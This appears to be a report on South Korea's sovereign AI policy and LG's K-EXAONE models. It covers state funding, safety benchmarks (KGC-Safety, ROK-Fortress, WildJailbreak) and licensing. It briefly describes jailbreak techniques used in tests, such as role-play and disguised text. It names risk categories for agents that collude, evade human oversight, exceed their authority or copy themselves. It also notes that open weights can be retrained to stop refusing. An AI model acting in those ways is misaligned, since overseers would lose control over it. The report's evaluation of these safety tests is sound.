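Bae's main argument for sovereign AI is that Korea would otherwise depend on global companies. At a press conference in July 2026, he asked whether Koreans could keep using today's AI services if these suddenly stopped or cost 20 or 100 times as much. He also expected states to control frontier models, the most capable ones, almost as they control nuclear weapons (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*).

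LG's leaders share the worry. Lim told The Asia Business Daily in September 2025 that Korea must not become technologically dependent, because AI can affect everyday work, shared norms and national culture. If AI mattered less, he said, the country could simply buy it from abroad. Honglak Lee said that a late start on language models brings poor returns on investment. LG also points to the gap in computing power with state-backed Chinese companies and to Korea's own shortage of AI chips and data centres, which the K-EXAONE technical report mentions.

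In the same 2025 interview, Lim played down the race for more parameters and said that efficient models with real value to users mattered more. By August 2026, he was defending the tripling of K-EXAONE's size as a strategic necessity (박). The two positions are compatible if efficiency matters among models of similar size, but the later one makes LG far more dependent on state computing power.

Korean industry already uses Chinese open-weight models, as Bae concedes, and this is the strongest objection to the case for sovereign AI. His warning about prices applies much more to online services than to these models, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines whatever the developer does next. The company depends on the developer only for newer versions, which is a real risk but one that would take longer to cause harm.

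Bae responded in his September post that the project's next goal should be AI that workplaces choose, rather than a few more points on benchmarks (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). He does not expect Korean services to replace all foreign ones soon. He wants to start with public services that foreign companies don't offer, and to have AI agents for the public ready from the second half of 2027 (헤럴드경제's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026)).

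Part of that demand will come from the state. The AI for Everyone (모두의 AI) programme has a 2027 budget of 250 billion won to offer people chatbots and agents that run on Korean models, with capacity for about 10 million users a day. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run it, so LG has no lead role in the largest public outlet for Korean models.

Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University thinks the government should go further and become the first customer of Korean AI companies. He wants public bodies to buy commercial services and build as few chatbots of their own as possible, so that start-ups gain a sales record to show other customers (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). But purchases that ministries make out of policy would be weak evidence of the models' quality.

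At the parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party said the project's results were far too thin for the publicity. He also said some people were calling the plans an "AI Daejang-dong", after a property development that became a corruption scandal. Bae answered that the August evaluation had consolidated Korea's position as the world's third AI power and that start-ups were growing around the project (서 and 안, 2026, *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*).

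Bae's best evidence is Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which lists eight notable Korean models for 2025, more than for any country except the United States and China. Eight is a respectable number, but the count does not measure how many people use the models or how far they trail the leading ones. K-EXAONE 2.5's gains in agent work give him a better answer about that gap than he had at the time of the August evaluation.

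### A separate frontier project

A third complaint is that the contest divides its computing power among too many companies. Several share it in the early rounds, and the winners emerge only after a year and a half, while foreign developers keep advancing. Ryu largely accepts this, and said the companies and experts he consulted agreed that Korea could catch up with frontier models only by concentrating resources.

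The government's answer is a second project, "frontier AI", on a different scale. Its core consists of 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion won for talent. These figures come from 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*:

3.85 + 0.8 + 0.025 = 4.675 trillion won

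That is probably why officials and reporters give the cost as either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won. More than four-fifths of it would be spent on chips.

The state would invest this money in return for a stake, whereas the existing project gives grants. Ryu expects private investors to put in a comparable amount. In parliament, Park spoke of 11 trillion won of private money on top of 5 trillion from the state, and asked whether the government would pressure companies to contribute.

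Bae and his deputy describe the aim differently. Bae wrote in September that Korea should build frontier AI that ranks with the best in the world. On 6 October he went further and said the country needed the capacity to lead AI development with the possibility of superintelligence in mind (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “프런티어 AI, 초지능 발전 역량 확보 차원*). He linked both state projects to national security as well as the economy. At the audit that day, he said frontier AI could help with cybersecurity and with problems humanity had not been able to solve.

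Ryu's version is more modest and more believable. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aimed instead for a model that comes close to China's best open ones. But Bae told lawmakers that the teams in the existing contest should come close to the open models used worldwide by the last round. If both men mean what they say, the new project has nearly the same target as the existing contest, even though it has ten times the chips and is supposed to surpass it.

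The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The frontier investment was due to come through a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The parties agreed to create the fund, the most contested part of the budget, but cut its spending by 6.4 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The AI budget, however, stayed at the 9.4 trillion won the government had proposed, including 4.6 trillion for the top-tier model, according to 김.

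The ministry planned to invite applications to build it as soon as the budget passed, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment. As of October, the ministry had not set the selection criteria, decided whether to set up a special company or seriously considered whether to admit foreign investors. LG may apply, and so may companies that never entered the existing contest. Ryu was considering giving the contest's two winners some advantage, but he did not want this to distort how the money was spent.

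Among the critics in 김's article, Park Ji-hwan, who runs the software company ThinkforBL, warned against dividing the budget unevenly, and Ko wanted a fixed share of the GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads a national AI research hub, asked the government not to forget young researchers while it tries to catch up.

### Bae's position

Bae heads the ministry that decides whether his former institute stays in the contest. The frontier project makes that decision more important. He told parliament that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. Under the plan he first considered, the contest's last two teams, which could have included LG, would have built the frontier model with at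 least 10,000 GPUs.

On 23 October, Park said that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a monopoly privilege for one group. Bae replied that the ministry had switched to a separate open call, and to investment instead of grants, because he had seen the risk of appearing to shower money on particular companies (서). Park also asked who had made the decision and where. Bae said that officials had kept minutes of only some meetings, and that the ministry had handed over everything in the official record. The finance authorities objected to releasing the first draft of the budget request, but Bae offered to let Park's office read it.

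This exchange concerned favouritism in general. In accounts of the two hearings, 서 does not mention Bae's years at LG or say whether Bae takes part in decisions that affect the institute.

The evaluation offers some protection from ministerial influence, because outsiders awarded most of the points in August. A minister would struggle to sway a random sample of the public or the Artificial Analysis index, where LG came last of the four. LG's lead among the experts was too small to suggest that anyone had skewed the scores in its favour. The ministry has more influence over the rules, including how many points each part carries and how much usability counts. It has yet to settle those rules for the round that will decide whether LG is one of the last two.

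## What LG's AI ethics principles require and how safety is tested

LG's rules on AI ethics are three years older than the state competition. The group announced its AI Ethics Principles on 24 August 2022, according to The Korea Economic Daily's *LG unveils AI ethics principles focusing on respect to humans* (2022). They apply to every LG employee who researches or uses AI, and they consist of five values:

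| Value | What LG asks of its staff |
|---|---|
| Humanity | Build AI that benefits people and society and respects human rights |
| Fairness | Prevent unfair discrimination by traits such as gender, age and disability, and set standards of fairness |
| Safety | Verify that systems are safe and robust, and keep looking for new risks |
| Accountability | Define who is responsible for what, and keep systems working as people intended |
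| Transparency | Help customers understand how the AI works, and follow set standards for algorithms and data |

The principles are worded so generally that an engineer could rarely tell from them whether a particular project breaks a rule. In practice, LG's procedures determine what the principles require. LG AI Research describes these procedures in its third annual ethics report, *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026).

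### Who applies the principles

A committee of the institute's executives makes the final decisions on ethical questions. Below it, the AI Ethics Office runs the risk reviews and trains staff. An AI Safety Task Force, which LG set up in 2025, works on the EXAONE models and services such as ChatEXAONE. Ethics officers from the main LG companies meet every quarter.

Every project at the institute goes through an AI Ethical Impact Assessment, which LG introduced in 2024. A team must complete the assessment before moving to the next stage of its project. The team describes the project and its likely level of risk, then lists specific risks and chooses a measure to address each one. It sorts the measures into four priority classes and gives each an owner and a deadline. When the project ends, LG checks whether the team carried out the measures.

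In 2025 LG identified 219 potential risks across about 60 projects. Data accounted for 60 per cent of them. The most common risk was unrepresentative data, at 19 per cent of the total. Unclear responsibilities came second at 14 per cent, up from 8 per cent the year before. LG attributes the increase to more work with outside partners. Copyright and poor data preparation followed at 13 per cent each.

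LG reports that teams dealt with 82.19 per cent of the risks, or 180 out of 219. It attributes the remaining 39 to project delays and to measures that teams moved to later phases or follow-up projects. LG breaks the results down by type of risk but not by priority, so the 39 could be minor or could include some of the most urgent. The project teams also identify the risks themselves. They know the work best, but they have a reason to list problems they can solve.

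Since 2023, LG has been developing a free online AI ethics course with UNESCO for AI specialists and policymakers, which it planned to release in the first half of 2026. The course's ten modules use more than 120 practical cases from 37 countries.

LG AI Research is also an authorised assessor for the ethics certificate of the IEEE, an international engineering body. In September 2025, a smart-home hub from LG Electronics became the first AI product to receive the certificate. LG AI Research assessed the hub, and the IEEE then did its own three-stage check, which was important because the assessor and the manufacturer belonged to the same group.

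### Checking the training data

LG reviews legal risks while it collects data, trains models and provides information, according to the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*. The reviews cover copyright, other intellectual property and personal information. LG describes its reviews of public dataset licences in the most detail.

A dataset's stated licence can be misleading, because many datasets are compilations of other datasets. LG found some that people had redistributed more than 16 times, and others that combined over 1,600 original sources. In February 2025 it introduced EXAONE Nexus, an AI agent that traces where a dataset came from:

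1. A researcher gives Nexus the dataset's web address.
2. Nexus reads the page and lists the dataset's sources and any tools that helped to produce it.
3. It follows links and papers to examine each source in the same way, until it finds no more.
4. It combines the results into a map of the data's origins.
5. It scores the dataset on 18 risk indicators, which legal experts designed, and assigns one of seven safety grades.
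6. A human lawyer makes the final decision.

LG used Nexus to examine 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use. It concluded that only 605 of them, about 21 per cent, could be used for commercial AI training. The rest contained material copied from the web without permission, or output from AI tools whose terms forbid using it to develop competing models.

These results depend on how well Nexus works. In LG AI Research's own comparison, Nexus traced data with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for human lawyers, and was 45 times as fast and about 700 times as cost-efficient. But it still got nearly a fifth of the tracing wrong, and lawyers who are less accurate than Nexus will struggle to catch its mistakes. Even so, so many licences are misleading that checking only the label would be reckless.

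LG tries to keep personal information out of K-EXAONE's training data, but it warns that some may remain and that the model may include it in an answer.

### K-AUT and the KGC-Safety test

To decide which answers are unsafe, LG uses a list of 226 risk categories called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, or K-AUT. LG wrote it because it considered existing lists too Western. The list has four parts:

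- **Universal Human Values** (55 categories) covers violence, self-harm, discrimination and privacy.
- **Social Safety** (75) covers disinformation, crime, cyberattacks and weapons.
- **Korean Sensitivity** (60) covers Korean history, politics and culture. One category, "Biased Political Expression", appears twice in the published list, so there are really 59.
- **Future Risk** (36) covers newer dangers, from AI agents that evade human oversight to countries' dependence on foreign technology.

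The Korean categories include hostility between the Yeongnam and Honam regions, ridicule of ancestral rites and denial of wartime sexual slavery. One sample question contains the claim that people who came from North Korea were never South Korean citizens, and asks how the law should treat them differently. These people are citizens with a constitutional right to equality, so a safe answer must not accept the claim, though a foreign model could easily do so.

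Other categories are more political. The criteria for the Korean part draw on the National Security Act, which punishes praise of North Korea. Two categories concern one-sided attacks on South Korea's alliance with the United States. One-sided praise of the alliance has no category of its own, though the general category on political bias may cover it. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with South Korean law and with what LG treats as settled history.

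LG turned the list into a test, KGC-Safety, with ten questions for each category. Of the 2,260 questions, 904 are plain, 452 are designed to trick the model, 452 run over several turns of conversation, and 452 test it in several languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini labels each answer safe or unsafe using five criteria for its category, and an answer that breaks any one of them fails. The score is the percentage of safe answers.

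These are the January 2026 results with reasoning on:

| | Total | Korean Sensitivity | Future Risk | Universal Human Values | Social Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.5 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 63.6 | 57.2 |

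K-EXAONE's biggest lead over gpt-oss-120b was on Korean matters. With reasoning off, K-EXAONE's total score fell to 88.4, meaning it gave unsafe answers about three times as often as with reasoning on. LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0, came last. The improvement in six months was impressive, but users had downloaded EXAONE 4.0 over 500,000 times in its first two weeks, and LG cannot recall those copies.

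The test is not the "independent validation" that LG calls it. The same 226 categories guided LG's red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the institute tried to provoke unsafe answers. LG then trained EXAONE on the weaknesses they found. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it means K-EXAONE, unlike its rivals, had been trained using the test's categories.

On WildJailbreak, a public test that LG did not write, gpt-oss-120b led instead, with a score of 98.2. K-EXAONE scored 89.9, so it gave unsafe answers more than five times as often as gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3 scored 85.5 and DeepSeek 79.1.

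K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 99.8 on KGC-Safety, LG's own test, in July 2026, failing four or five of the 2,260 questions. The test can therefore no longer measure much improvement. The score also does not show that the model is still helpful on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused every question would probably score close to 100.

### ROK-Fortress, a test from outside LG

LG's other safety score for K-EXAONE 2.0 comes from ROK-Fortress, a test by the American data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,235 tasks on national security and public safety, covering chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons; terrorism and political violence; crime; and leaks of military or infrastructure secrets. Each harmful request uses a trick such as role-play or disguised text, and comes with a harmless question on the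 same subject to catch models that refuse too much.

Just over half the tasks refer to particular places or institutions. Each of these tasks has four versions, which combine English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. For example, the American base at Groom Lake becomes South Korea's Anheung test site. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the language from the effect of the setting.

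Three language models judge each answer by majority vote. They check it for up to seven kinds of harmful content, which carry weights of one to three according to their severity. Suppose a task has three items with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer contains the first and the last:

Risk = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) × 100 ≈ 67

A safe refusal scores zero. A model's result is its average over all the tasks, so a lower number is safer.

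The 14 models scored from 6 to 51. The first K-EXAONE was in the higher-risk group, along with DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and two other Korean models. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest risk, and Upstage's Solar Open did better than K-EXAONE. Lee and colleagues advise caution in ranking the Korean models, because red-teamers had refined the prompts against American models. But prompts refined this way should work best on American models, so this does little to explain K-EXAONE's poor result. In K-EXAONE's favour, Lee and colleagues conclude that Korean models balance safety and usefulness well.

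K-EXAONE's risk fell by 12 points when the setting changed from the United States to Korea, the largest drop of any model. LG's attention to Korean matters may explain this, though the study did not test the cause. The drop benefits Korean users more than people elsewhere, who can also download the model.

On the K-EXAONE 2.0 model card, LG AI Research reports a ROK-Fortress score of 89.5 for the new model and 60.9 for its predecessor, where higher is better. Qwen3.5 scored 86.1, GLM-5.1 73.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.6. The card doesn't include a formula, but LG may have subtracted the risk score from 100. If so, K-EXAONE's risk score fell from 39.1 to 10.5.

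This result is better evidence than the 99.8, because outsiders wrote the questions. But LG itself published the score, and 791 of the tasks and their scoring criteria are public. There is no sign that LG trained on them. The AI Safety Institute could settle this by running K-EXAONE 2.0 on the 444 tasks that are still private.

LG also presented the two results as a single average of 94.6, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'*. The scores on LG's own test and the outside one were ten points apart, which the average does not show. The card's results table no longer includes WildJailbreak, so it does not show whether LG has caught up with gpt-oss-120b on that test.

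### Severe risks and the AI Basic Act

K-AUT names some ways people could lose control of AI. It has five categories for AI agents, including agents that collude, evade human oversight, exceed their authority or copy themselves. Each category has ten questions in KGC-Safety, for a total of 50 out of 2,260, or about 2 per cent. A test of written answers cannot show whether a model would do these things when it has tools. This weakness matters more now that LG is training K-EXAONE for agent work.

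Some leading developers publish frameworks that name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. The chapter on LG's "AI Safety Framework" in the ethics report covers K-AUT, red-teaming and safety training but sets no such levels. In the report's foreword, Honglak Lee and Lim warn of a different danger, that a few early leaders will take most of AI's rewards and leave others technologically dependent.

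South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on the developers of very large models. They must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents. The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. K-EXAONE's pre-training took 1.52 × 10^24:

10^26 / (1.52 × 10^24) ≈ 66

LG would have needed 66 times as much computing to reach the threshold. The model card for K-EXAONE 2.0 gives no total, but the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter and token shows how much text it would take:

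10^26 / (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 trillion tokens

That is about 40 times the compute LG used to pre-train the first K-EXAONE, so K-EXAONE 2.0 is almost certainly below the threshold too. These duties therefore probably do not apply to LG's current models. The Act's rules on high-impact uses and on labelling AI-generated content do not depend on training compute.

### Rules for the users of an open model

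The K-EXAONE 2.0 model card forbids malicious use that leads the model to produce output "violating LG AI's ethical principles". But the card also lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which sets no ethical limits on use. The licence for the first K-EXAONE included such limits, and LG could demand written proof that a user who broke them had destroyed every copy.

The January *K-EXAONE Technical Report* contains almost the same sentence, but the licence still supported it then. LG may have kept the sentence when it changed the licence. It now reads more like a request than a condition, and the card lists no penalty for ignoring it. Someone who gets the model from a third party may never see it. The principles would also make poor rules for the public, because LG wrote them for its own staff. For example, a duty to define roles and responsibilities does not tell a user which requests are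 prohibited.

LG gave up less control than it may seem when it replaced the old licence, because that licence could not stop anyone from misusing a copy on a private computer. LG has most of its control before release, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.
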